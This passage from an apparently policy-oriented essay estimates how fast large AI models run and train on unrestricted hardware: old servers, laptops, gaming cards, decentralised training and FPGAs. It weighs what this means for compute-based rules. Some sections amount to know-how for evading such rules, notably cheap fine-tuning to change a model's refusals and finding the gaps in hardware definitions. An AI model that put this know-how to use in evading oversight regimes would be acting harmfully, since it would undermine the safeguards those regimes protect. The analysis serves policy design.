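Either way, a billion-weight model is small by current standards, and few people would wait a day for an answer from one.

### Gemma 4 on retired servers

Discarded company servers are a more serious substitute. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes a recycled server with one eight-core Intel Xeon processor from 2016, 128 GB of old, slow memory and no graphics processor. The server runs Google's Gemma 4 26B, a model with 25.2 billion weights, at what the post calls reading speed.

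Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to small sub-networks called experts, 128 in each layer. For each token, a router picks eight experts per layer, so only 3.8 billion weights are active. Each weight takes up slightly more than a byte, so the server has to move about 4 GB per token, compared with more than 25 GB for an ordinary model of the same size.

Technical City's *Xeon E5-2620 v4* lists a maximum memory bandwidth of 68.3 GB a second for this processor, so moving 4 GB takes about 0.06 seconds. The eight cores can theoretically perform around 540 billion operations a second, so the arithmetic would take 0.014 seconds. The estimate is 17 tokens a second if the data transfer and arithmetic fully overlap, and about 14 if they don't overlap at all. The server's owner later timed one short answer at 11.94 tokens a second while the machine was running other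 jobs.

The close match is partly luck. The listed bandwidth is for a newer type of memory than the server has, which makes the estimate too high. But the server also uses speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts up to three tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so one round of fetching can yield several tokens. Step 2 assumes one token per pass, which can make the estimate too low if the small model drafts well.

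*Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes an even older machine, a storage server with two Xeons from 2013 that cost less than $300. It generates 5.2 tokens a second. The memory attached to just one of its processors can in theory move about 60 GB a second, enough for 15 tokens a second. Slow arithmetic probably explains part of the shortfall, because the server processes prompts at only about 16 tokens a second, even though it can use each weight it fetches for several prompt tokens. If each generated token takes 1/16 of a second for arithmetic and another 1/15 for moving data, the server should generate roughly eight tokens a second, which is still about 50% more than Findley measured.

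At five tokens a second, about as fast as most people read, a 500-token answer takes just over a minute and a half. A 2,000-token prompt, which is a few pages of text, takes two minutes to process before the answer begins.

### Kimi K3 on a laptop

Kimi K3 is a much harder case. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026, and at its launch only two proprietary models ranked above it on one leading index, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Its 2.78 trillion weights take up 1.42 terabytes, about 22 times the memory of a 64 GB MacBook Pro. It still runs on that laptop with an engine called *WARP*, formerly WASTE.

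Like Gemma 4, K3 is a mixture of experts, with 896 experts in each layer and 16 active per token. The engine keeps in memory the part of the model that every token uses and leaves the experts on the laptop's internal disk. For each token, it reads about 17 GB of chosen experts from the disk. The disk delivers 12.78 GB a second, so this should take about 1.3 seconds and cap the speed at 0.75 tokens a second.

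The first release ran at 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second, or about 25 minutes for 500 tokens. According to a profile in a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model, disk reads took 53.5 per cent of the three seconds per token, about 1.6 seconds, and computation took nearly all the rest. The engine read and computed in turn, so the two times added together. If they had overlapped completely, the reads alone would have limited the speed to about 0.62 tokens a second. The developers then rewrote the engine to read ahead while it computes, and the speed rose to between 0.45 and 0.62. Some of the gain came from other improvements, but the four steps had estimated the upper limit correctly.

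Even the engine's own developer got the estimate wrong. Bambini, in *The WASTE inference engine*, had projected 1 to 1.5 tokens a second from tests on a smaller model of the same family, but had underestimated both the computation time and the memory taken up by the shared part of the model, which left less room to keep recently used experts. Some effects are hard to foresee from specifications. When the developers let the engine keep 23 GB of experts in memory instead of 17, it read less from disk but ran about eight times slower, because the laptop ran short of memory and began moving data to and from disk on its own.

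Sources differ on how many of K3's weights are active. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, written before the weights came out, estimates 50 billion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the official description, gives 104 billion. These figures can be checked against the published dimensions. Each expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, or 33 million weights. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers come to 48.6 billion, and at three bits each they fill 17 binary gigabytes, which is what the engine reads. The shared part uses another 27 GB of memory at about four bits per weight, so it holds roughly 55 billion. The total matches Moonshot's 104 billion, while the 50 billion estimate is close to the count for the experts alone.

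K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, but only about half of its active weights have to come from disk. Assuming that all of them did would give disk reads of about 39 GB per token, which would take three seconds. The first release's total time was also three seconds, but the match is a coincidence.

### What compression costs

The laptop runs a compressed version of the model that Moonshot published. The developers stored the experts' weights at three bits each instead of four to shrink the files from 1.42 TB to 982 GB. In the discussion on Moonshot AI's page, a reviewer puts the resulting error at 19.4 per cent in the experts' weights and 11.8 per cent in the rest.

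Those percentages don't translate directly into wrong answers, because errors in billions of weights partly cancel out. The developers also report that the engine's final scores match a reference program's to within a few parts in a million, but such a close match is possible only if the reference uses the same compressed weights. The match confirms that the engine calculates correctly, but it doesn't show how much worse the compressed model is than the original. Measuring that would require running both versions on the same set of difficult tasks.

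Compression has a limit. When Bambini cut the shared part of the model from four bits per weight to three, text quality collapsed. Moonshot had trained the experts, but not the shared part, to tolerate rough weights. Using fewer experts per token has a similar limit. With eight experts instead of 16, the model ran about 1.5 times as fast on the laptop and continued the test prompts the same way. With four, it stopped following the prompt within a few tokens.

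The earlier point that a model is just as capable on a slow machine as on a fast one applies when both machines use the same weights. But people whose machines have little memory have a strong incentive to use worse weights. A regulator who relies on machines being slow may therefore also benefit from a drop in quality, though that drop may not be large for K3.

### The cost of imitating another machine

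The cases so far all involve programs written or adapted for the machine that runs them. Emulation removes the need to adapt them, and since Turing's work, theorems have set upper bounds on the time it adds.

If the imitated machine has several tapes, each with its own reading position, and the universal machine has only one tape, the obvious method is to copy all the tapes side by side onto that one and mark the positions. To imitate a single step, the universal machine has to sweep across everything written so far to find the marks. A run of T steps can fill T squares, so imitating it can take T times T steps, or a trillion trillion steps for a run of a trillion.

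Frederick Hennie and Richard Stearns published a much faster method in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966). A second tape for scratch work lets the universal machine keep every reading position at one fixed spot and shift the contents of the imitated tapes past it. It stores the contents on either side of that spot in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 squares and so on, each with some empty space, so most shifts disturb only the smallest blocks. A block of 1,024 squares needs rearranging only about once every 1,024 steps, so on average it adds the same amount of work per step as a small block. The total work per step therefore depends on the number of block sizes, which grows as the logarithm of T. A trillion steps need about 40 sizes, so the imitation takes about 40 trillion steps, times a constant that depends on the machine being imitated.

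Real computers can do better, because they can jump to any address in memory instead of moving along a tape. An emulator on an ordinary computer takes a roughly constant amount of time per instruction, however long the program runs. An interpreter, which decodes each instruction every time it comes up, typically runs 10 to 100 times slower than a program written for the machine. A translating emulator converts a block of foreign instructions into native ones once and reuses the result. Apple's Rosetta 2, which runs programs for Intel chips on Apple's own, loses about 20 to 30 per cent of the speed on many programs. Translators between less similar machines can be several times slower than native code.

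Software poorly matched to the hardware can slow a computation far more than emulation does. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers, the kind of arithmetic that makes up most of a language model's computation. Plain Python, an interpreted language, took about seven hours. A simple version in C, a compiled language, was 47 times faster. A version tuned to use all 18 cores of the same server and their special instructions took 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster than the Python version. So an estimate based on a chip's specifications assumes that someone has written good software for it.

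People who want to run a model rarely need emulation, because the program is short and the arithmetic is standard. EXO Labs started from llama2.c, a 700-line program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, and compiled it on the Pentium II with a 26-year-old compiler. The main change was to move variable declarations to the start of each function.

Ryan Williams of MIT proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that any computation of t steps on a multi-tape Turing machine can be redone with memory proportional to √(t log t). The best earlier result, from the 1970s, saved only a factor of log t. For a trillion steps, Williams's bound is about six million tape squares, times a constant, while the original computation might have filled a trillion. This might seem to weaken any rule that relies on limited memory.

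The simulation saves memory by recomputing results instead of storing them. Williams divides the run into stretches so short that each can touch only a small part of the tapes. When a later stretch needs an earlier result, the simulation recomputes it with a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses memory already holding other data. This takes time that can grow exponentially with the memory used. In the example, the bound on the number of steps is 2 to the power of several million, a number with more than a million digits. The theorem also doesn't count the memory that holds the input, so a model's weights would still need a disk. It is a major result about what memory is needed in principle, but it doesn't help anyone run a large model on a small device. Reading weights from disk, as K3's engine does, saves memory while keeping the run time practical.

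### AI agents make porting cheaper

Until recently, good software for an unusual chip required a programmer who knew that chip well. Such programmers were scarce, which made rules that didn't restrict old or unusual hardware somewhat harder to get around, but AI agents are now removing that scarcity.

For example, the program from the point.free post crashed on startup on Findley's server because its fast routines used instructions that Intel introduced a generation after Findley's processors. Findley, who is not a C++ programmer, first tried a free AI model, which came close to fixing the program. Claude, running on the server, then got it working.

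The difficult part was an error that the program did not report. With the fast routines switched off, it skipped two steps in the experts' calculations. About 240 blocks of results in every pass therefore contained whatever was already in memory, and the model produced fluent-looking gibberish in several languages. Claude printed the raw scores for the next token and found that they averaged +16 when they should have been close to zero. Random corruption would not have shifted them so uniformly, so Claude looked for results that the program never computed. It found the two missing steps and replaced them with slower ones that the old processors could perform. Findley ran the experiments and recognised when the output was right.

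The engine for K3 was built in a similar way. According to *WARP*, people supplied the ideas and decisions and language models wrote the code, because nothing else would have let them test ideas fast enough. In March, Willison (2026) described hobbyists who ran automated research loops to find further speedups for large models on small machines. One ran a model with 397 billion weights on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second, and another ran K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, on a 128 GB Mac at about 1.7 tokens a second.

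These are successes reported by enthusiasts, who have little reason to write up their failures, and none of them compares the cost with a human expert's. They still show that a person without specialist skills can now port demanding software to a chip the software's developers never considered. AI agents can close the gap between a program's actual speed and the maximum estimated in the four steps, as they did for K3, but they do not raise the machine's bandwidth. To exceed that maximum, they have to reduce the data per token by compressing the weights or reusing them.

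### Which uses a slow machine can serve

Whether a model is fast enough for a task depends mainly on how many tokens the task needs. A short answer might take 500 tokens. A model that reasons at length might generate 10,000 for a difficult question, most of which the user never reads. K3 always reasons before it answers, so the wait is longer than the length of its visible text suggests. An agent working on a software project can easily generate 100,000 tokens.

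| Model and machine | Tokens a second | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's own service | 62 | 8 seconds | 3 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Gemma 4 26B, 2016 server | 12 | 42 seconds | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Gemma 4 26B, 2013 server | 5.2 | 1.6 minutes | 32 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| Kimi K3, laptop, newer engine | 0.6 | 14 minutes | 4.6 hours | 1.9 days |
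| Kimi K3, laptop, first engine | 0.33 | 25 minutes | 8.4 hours | 3.5 days |
| Billion-weight model, Pentium II (extrapolated) | 0.0093 | 15 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

Someone who wants a single dangerous piece of information from K3 can type the question into the laptop in the evening and read a long, reasoned reply at breakfast. No slowdown in the top five rows would prevent this, so a rule meant to prevent it has to keep people from getting the weights.

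Low speed limits agents much more. An agent works through a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before, such as reading files, making a change, running a test and reading the result. A second laptop can run a second job, but it barely speeds up the first unless someone splits the model between the two machines. The agent also has to read far more than it writes. K3's first engine read prompts at 0.47 tokens a second, hardly faster than it generated text, so 20,000 tokens of files would take almost 12 hours before the agent did anything. An attack on a computer network whose defenders respond within hours would not be feasible at that speed. A slow search for flaws in software that nobody is about to change might still be worth the wait.

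Low speed is most limiting when a model has to serve many people. At 0.6 tokens a second, a laptop produces about 52,000 tokens a day, or roughly 100 short answers. A service that gives a million such answers a day would need nearly 10,000 laptops. Data centres increase their output by handling many users at once, which lets them use each weight they fetch for all of those users, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out. The laptop gains less from this because different users' tokens need different experts. Processing 16 prompt tokens together reduced its engine's disk reads by a factor of only 2.35. Even data centres face a trade-off between a low cost per token and a fast answer for each user. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off, including the delays between chips.

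A laptop is also far from the best substitute hardware. In the discussion on Moonshot AI's page, the developers mention servers with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, which could hold all of K3 without needing to read weights from disk. Technical City lists a server processor that can read up to 460.8 GB a second from memory. At half a byte per weight, K3's 104 billion active weights take up 52 GB, so such a server could generate at most about nine tokens a second. If it fell short of that limit by as much as the older servers did, it would generate between three and six. That is close to reading speed for a near-frontier model running on a machine with no AI chip. Such a server costs far more than a laptop, but any medium-sized company could buy one, and a rule that covered only AI chips would not apply to it.

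### How long the best models stay out of reach

These estimates are for models whose weights people already have. To judge how long a rule can keep a level of capability away from ordinary hardware, a lawmaker also needs to know how long downloadable models take to match the best ones.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Many of these open models are as unwieldy as K3. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to August 2025, covered models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090. The best of them matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

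Restrictions can't rely on such a card being too slow to run a useful model. The card has 32 GB of memory and moves about 1,800 GB a second, so a model with 32 billion weights at half a byte each (16 GB in total) could generate up to about 110 tokens a second. That is fast enough for agents or a small service.

Both lags depend on developers continuing to publish weights, and they could stop by choice or because a law forbids it. If they continue and the pattern holds, a rule that keeps a new frontier model off ordinary hardware delays comparable performance on a gaming card by about a year at most on benchmarks, and perhaps a little longer in practice.

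## How to estimate what training would take on unrestricted hardware

People who can't get a model's weights can try to train a similar model themselves. Training is much harder than inference to move to substitute hardware, because it takes far more arithmetic and the chips sharing the work have to keep exchanging results.

### Six operations per weight per token

Inference takes two operations per active weight for each token. Training runs the same forward pass on every token of the training text, then works backwards through the network to compute how each weight should change. This backward pass adds four operations per active weight for each token.

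Take the neuron with weights 6 and −4 that fell short of its target by 2 on the inputs 5 and 3. To correct the first weight, the program multiplies the shortfall by the input, 2 × 5, and adds the product to a running total for that weight over a batch of examples. If the input 5 came from a neuron in an earlier layer, that neuron's weights need correcting too. The program therefore multiplies the shortfall by the weight, 2 × 6, and adds the product to the corrections from other neurons that used the same input. Together with the forward pass, that makes six operations:

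total operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens.

A training run that anyone can follow online provides a check on the formula. Marin, an open research project, started training a mixture-of-experts model in August 2026. The model has 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin planned to train it on about 18.75 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 2.6 × 10^24 operations. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), puts the total at about 2.7 × 10^24. The formula's estimate should be slightly low because it leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

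Training also needs more memory than running a model. The usual method stores a precise copy of each weight, its latest correction and two running averages that smooth the corrections, about 16 bytes per weight. A 32 GB gaming card that can run a model with 32 billion weights has room to train only about two billion this way.

### How long 10^26 operations take

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card can in theory perform about 2.1 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A well-tuned program might sustain 10^14. At that rate, one card would take 10^12 seconds, or almost 32,000 years, to perform 10^26 operations, so 32,000 cards would take about a year if there were no delays in communication between them. At their launch price of $2,000 each, the cards would cost $64 million, and they would draw about 18 megawatts. This is beyond the means of hobbyists, but not of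 large companies or governments.

In real training runs, chips average well below their theoretical maximum speed. Marin's training run uses 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. To finish in three months, each chip has to average about 4.4 × 10^14 operations a second, less than a fifth of its maximum. If the gaming cards also averaged less than a fifth of their maximum, the job would need more than 80,000 of them for a year.

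On an 18-core server with ordinary processors, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables in 0.41 seconds. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, about 137 billion, so the server performed 335 billion a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 9.5 million years. The test used more precise numbers than training requires, so a program written for training might run a few times faster, but it would still take millions of years.

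What counts as an ordinary processor is changing, however. Since 2023, Intel has sold server processors with built-in units for multiplying tables of numbers. A 56-core model has a theoretical maximum of roughly 10^14 operations a second, about half the gaming card's. A rule that covered only graphics processors would exempt these server processors.

The largest well-documented training run on general-purpose processors is probably that of Fugaku-LLM, which a group of Japanese universities and companies released in 2024. They trained its 13 billion weights on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 processors of the Fugaku supercomputer, which has no graphics chips. By the formula, that is 3 × 10^22 operations, about one three-thousandth of 10^26. Such hardware can therefore train a useful language model, but this one was small even for 2024, and training it took about 9 per cent of a national supercomputer's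 processors.

### A model that needs a hundredth of the operations

If a model needs only 10^24 operations, 320 gaming cards could train it in a year under the same assumptions. The cards would cost about $640,000, which a small company could afford. Training it on the older servers would still take 95,000 of them. So how well scale protects against training on gaming cards depends heavily on how many operations a capable model needs, which outsiders have probably been overestimating.

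Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to good results.

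backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, because computers outside the monitoring might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov also argued that the effect on such treaties depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, which Anthropic's figure doesn't settle. Anthropic itself has urged lawmakers since June to set legal thresholds at 10^25, because a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

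The number of operations needed for a given level of capability also falls over time, as researchers find better training methods and better data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C and related it to the number of training operations F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k measures the benefit of extra computing and b measures the quality of the methods. A comparison of Llama models of different sizes, which Meta had trained with the same recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, F can shrink each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, while C stays constant.

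If the operations needed for training fall sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about two years and seven months. But the sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4 a year, the Llama 3.1 family implies 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no gain, to 50. An older measurement is much lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the operations needed to match one 2012 image-recognition network fell 44-fold in seven years. At that pace, a hundredfold reduction takes almost nine years.

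Progress may have sped up since then. OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training stages. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Both larger training runs and better methods can lower the loss, so the faster fall doesn't directly measure a gain in efficiency. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of what the finished models can do have not accelerated as much.

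People with unrestricted hardware may not get the full benefit of better training methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, and that some hurt small ones. The hardware can also reduce the gain. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts design with 129 billion weights should have trained 6.7 times as efficiently as the project's older design, but achieved only 3.6 times on Google's TPU v4 AI chips. Developers also keep their best methods secret. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and if they lack some of its methods, a newcomer probably lacks more.

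### Training over slow links

The 32,000 cards would also have to work together. In ordinary training, every machine holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After each step, the machines average their corrections so the copies stay identical. For a model with 72 billion weights, at four bytes per correction, each machine has to send 288 GB per step. Over an internet connection that uploads 110 megabits a second, this takes almost six hours, while the arithmetic for the step might take 40 seconds. Links can be a problem even between supercomputers. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, says slow interconnects were part of why people thought it infeasible to pretrain a trillion-weight model on shared public machines.

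In 2023, Google researchers published DiLoCo, a way to reduce this traffic. Each machine trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others, then sends only how far its weights have moved since the last exchange. Suppose two machines both start with a weight of 6. After 30 steps on different texts, one has reached 6.4 and the other 6.2. The average movement is 0.3, so both continue from 6.3. (DiLoCo also adds some momentum from previous rounds, which improves the result.) The exchanges can't be too rare, because the copies drift apart between them and averaging works less well if they drift too far.

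The largest public run of this kind so far added heavy compression. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Machines exchanged results every 30 steps. From every block of 4,096 weight changes, each machine sent only the 64 largest, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to the next round. This cut each message to less than 1/146 of its full size. Total traffic was more than 4,000 times smaller than if machines had sent full messages after every step.

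Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point, though no more than 20 contributed to any one round. A program tested each contribution on a sample of text and rejected bad ones.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations (from the formula) | Chips | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 Nvidia H100s | 82% |
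| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | not given | not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 160 Nvidia B200s | 94.5% |

The figure of 94.5 per cent for time spent computing comes from rounds of 20 minutes of computing followed by 70 seconds of communication. Those 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give. With 20 participants, each has to send about 2 GB and receive about 37 GB per round, even after compression. Receiving that much takes ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. Perhaps the 500-megabit limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips separately. But even with ten-minute downloads, the chips would have been computing for over 60 per cent of the time, so slow links no longer prevent training at this scale.

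The finished model is roughly as good as a 2023 model of its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, though Llama 2 did better on several other tests. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on the same exam, about what guessing would give with four options per question, so keeping the machines busy does not guarantee a good model.

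Covenant-72B's batch sizes and average number of participants imply about 80 days of training. The same network would need more than 45 years to reach 10^26 operations. Each participant used at least eight B200s, which were some of the best chips available. Training over slow links therefore helps people get around a rule against large clusters much more than a rule against advanced chips.

A participant using gaming cards would need many of them, because each participant has to hold a full copy of the model and its training data in memory. For a model with 72 billion weights, that takes at least 36 cards with 32 GB each. The cards in each group have to exchange results within every step, so they need fast links to each other even if the groups are far apart. Forty cards would do arithmetic about as fast as one Covenant participant, and a one-year run of 10^26 operations would take about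 800 such groups. It isn't clear that training would still work well with so many groups, since each extra copy of the model adds less to the average.

Breakdowns are another problem at this scale. If each card fails once a year, one of the 32,000 fails every 16 minutes, and in ordinary training a single failure can stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version in which groups work at their own pace and a central program merges whatever has arrived. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year, a single synchronised group did useful work 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for 16 independent groups. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the method would still help anyone using unreliable, mismatched machines.

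### Training from scratch, fine-tuning and copying

All of these obstacles apply to training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning starts with finished weights and adjusts them with comparatively little extra training. Copying a model only moves a file. The amount of computation required differs enormously, even in the table, which includes only arithmetic and ignores that the larger jobs don't fit on one machine.

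| Job | Operations | One gaming card | One 18-core server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model that takes 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 32,000 years | 9.5 million years |
| Train Marin's 535-billion-weight model | 2.7 × 10^24 | 860 years | 260,000 years |
| Train Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 150 years | 45,000 years |
| Fine-tune all of Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens | 6.4 × 10^21 | 2 years | 600 years |
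| Fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model with an adapter on 10 million tokens | 3.2 × 10^17 | about 1 hour | 11 days |
| Copy finished weights | none | download time | download time |

Lidin and colleagues did the fourth job in the table to turn their model into a chatbot, using 1.3 per cent as many tokens as the original training. The adapter job takes even fewer resources, because training only the adapter's weights saves most of the additional memory and about a third of the arithmetic. Ten million tokens is about 20,000 answers of 500 tokens, enough to change a model's style or which requests it refuses. An old server with no AI chip can train on that many tokens in under two weeks, so neither scale nor a rule on advanced chips protects against small changes of this kind.

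Later training can also improve a model's capabilities, not just change its style. Radar Digital reports data from Kaplan showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. An amateur could not necessarily repeat them with little computing, because developers now use a lot of it at this stage too. But much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which separate machines can do without exchanging anything along the way, so this stage should suit scattered hardware better than pretraining does.

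The amount of computation that training requires helps a rule only against training from scratch, and only while nobody outside the rule's reach has the weights of a comparable model. It doesn't help keep a published model off people's computers, because they can download the model instead of training one. At 500 megabits a second, downloading all 1.42 terabytes of Kimi K3 takes a little over six hours.

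## Reconfigurable chips and accidental computers

The substitute hardware discussed so far has been laptops, retired servers and gaming cards, which a careful rule can at least name because everyone knows they are computers. Other products fall outside a rule because the people who wrote its definitions didn't think of them as computers, or didn't think of them as computers for AI. Most of these products are extremely slow, but a few can compete with data-centre chips. Graphics cards were once overlooked in the same way.

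### How to find what a definition misses

A hardware rule usually identifies a chip by its purpose ("AI accelerator"), its design ("graphics processor") or its performance (operations per second). Someone looking for gaps in the rule can search, for each property, for products that lack it but can still do the arithmetic. A product needs storage it can read and write, an operation whose result depends on the stored data, and a way to repeat that operation. If it has all three, and enough storage, it can probably run a model. The four-step estimate then shows how long the model would take to produce an answer, which could be anywhere from minutes to centuries.

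Data sheets settle most of this for chips, but software is harder to search. The essayist Gwern's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* catalogues systems that turned out to be Turing-complete although nobody designed them to be. It also lists signs of such systems, including a search-and-replace feature and parts that change according to their neighbours, as spreadsheet cells do. Other signs are a scripting interface, even if its maker has locked it down, and an operation that takes longer on some data than on other data.

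Gwern's list of surprisingly Turing-complete systems leaves out text editors, configuration formats and most games, because so many of them are Turing-complete that another example would not be surprising. A rule that covered every Turing-complete system would include slide shows and card games, just as Hollings's bill would have covered a singing toy hamster, so a usable definition has to depend on speed.

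### Inside an FPGA

The most important product a definition might miss is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. Engineers use FPGAs in radar sets, medical scanners and mobile-phone masts, so a general ban would do a lot of harm.

An FPGA consists mainly of lookup tables. A lookup table is a tiny memory that holds the right output for every possible input. Three input bits have eight combinations, so eight stored bits can define any function of three bits. Two such tables replace the nine NAND gates of the one-bit adder described earlier:

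| Inputs *a*, *b*, *c* | First table (sum) | Second table (carry) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the user overwrites the carry column with seven 0s and a final 1, that table outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1. This changes what the circuit does without changing the chip's physical structure. Most modern FPGAs use six-input tables, which hold 64 bits each.

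Wires run between the tables in a grid, with switches at many of the crossings, and a stored bit opens or closes each switch. Flip-flops, which each hold one bit until the next tick of the chip's clock, let a circuit keep earlier results. Multipliers made of lookup tables take up a lot of room, so manufacturers also include ready-made slices that multiply and add. They scatter blocks of memory among the slices. One AMD card, the Alveo U55C, has 1.3 million lookup tables, 2.73 million flip-flops, 9,024 arithmetic slices and 4,032 memory blocks (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA*).

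To use the chip, an engineer describes a circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog or in a restricted form of C. A program translates the description into lookup tables and slices, chooses a place on the chip for each, and searches for routes for the wires. It then produces a bitstream, a file with a setting for every table and switch. Loading this file configures the chip as the described circuit. The search for routes can fail even when the chip has plenty of unused parts. One of Gupta and colleagues' designs had 88,725 signals without a route.

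If the description specifies a processor, with registers, an adder and a circuit that decodes instructions, the FPGA becomes a processor and runs ordinary software. A small processor takes one or two thousand lookup tables, so the U55C has room for hundreds. An FPGA is therefore as universal as any computer with the same storage, though few people would buy one to use as a processor, since a real processor is cheaper and faster. The other option is to describe a circuit for one particular model, which avoids much of the Turing tax.

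An FPGA does nothing until someone loads a bitstream, so a customs officer who asks what the chip is for will get no useful answer. People can copy a bitstream over the internet as easily as they copy model weights. A rule on FPGAs therefore has to be based on capacity, such as the number of arithmetic slices or the memory bandwidth.

### A language model made of stored answers

FPGAs have much lower peak speeds than graphics processors. AMD's V80, a data-centre FPGA card, can perform at most 25 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, while Nvidia's A100 can perform 624 trillion. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that an A100 with well-tuned software generates text two to six times faster than the best earlier FPGA designs.

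He and colleagues closed the gap by looking up answers instead of calculating them. An FPGA has many small memories that it can read at the same time, and the V80 has about 15 times as many separate memory units as the A100. Suppose two neighbouring weights are 1 and 3, and pairs of inputs tend to lie near (6, 2) or (4, 5). A program calculates the dot products for both pairs in advance, which are 1 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 and 1 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 19, and stores them. When the input (6, 3) arrives, the chip finds that (6, 2) is the closer pair and fetches 12, although the exact answer is 15. Errors like this partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, and He and colleagues retrained the model to tolerate them.

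The design also rounds each pair of weights to one of 16 typical pairs, because separate tables for every pair would take up far more memory than the model. With 64 typical input pairs, a single table of 64 × 16 = 1,024 answers can serve 512 pairs of weights. The conversion took about 10 hours of A100 time, and only one person has to do it for each model.

They tested the design on Qwen 3 1.7B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

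| Graphics processor and number format | Speed of the V80 relative to it |
|---|---|
| AMD MI210, 8-bit | 3.29 times |
| Nvidia A100, 16-bit | 1.46 times |
| Nvidia A100, 8-bit | 1.21 times |
| Nvidia A100, 4-bit | 1.10 times |
| Nvidia A100, 8-bit, Qwen 3 32B (extrapolated) | 1.2 times |
| Nvidia A100, 4-bit, Qwen 3 32B (extrapolated) | 0.8 times |

The V80 also produced 3.05 to 6.60 times as many tokens for the same energy. Achieving this lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, from 33.1 to 30.8 per cent.

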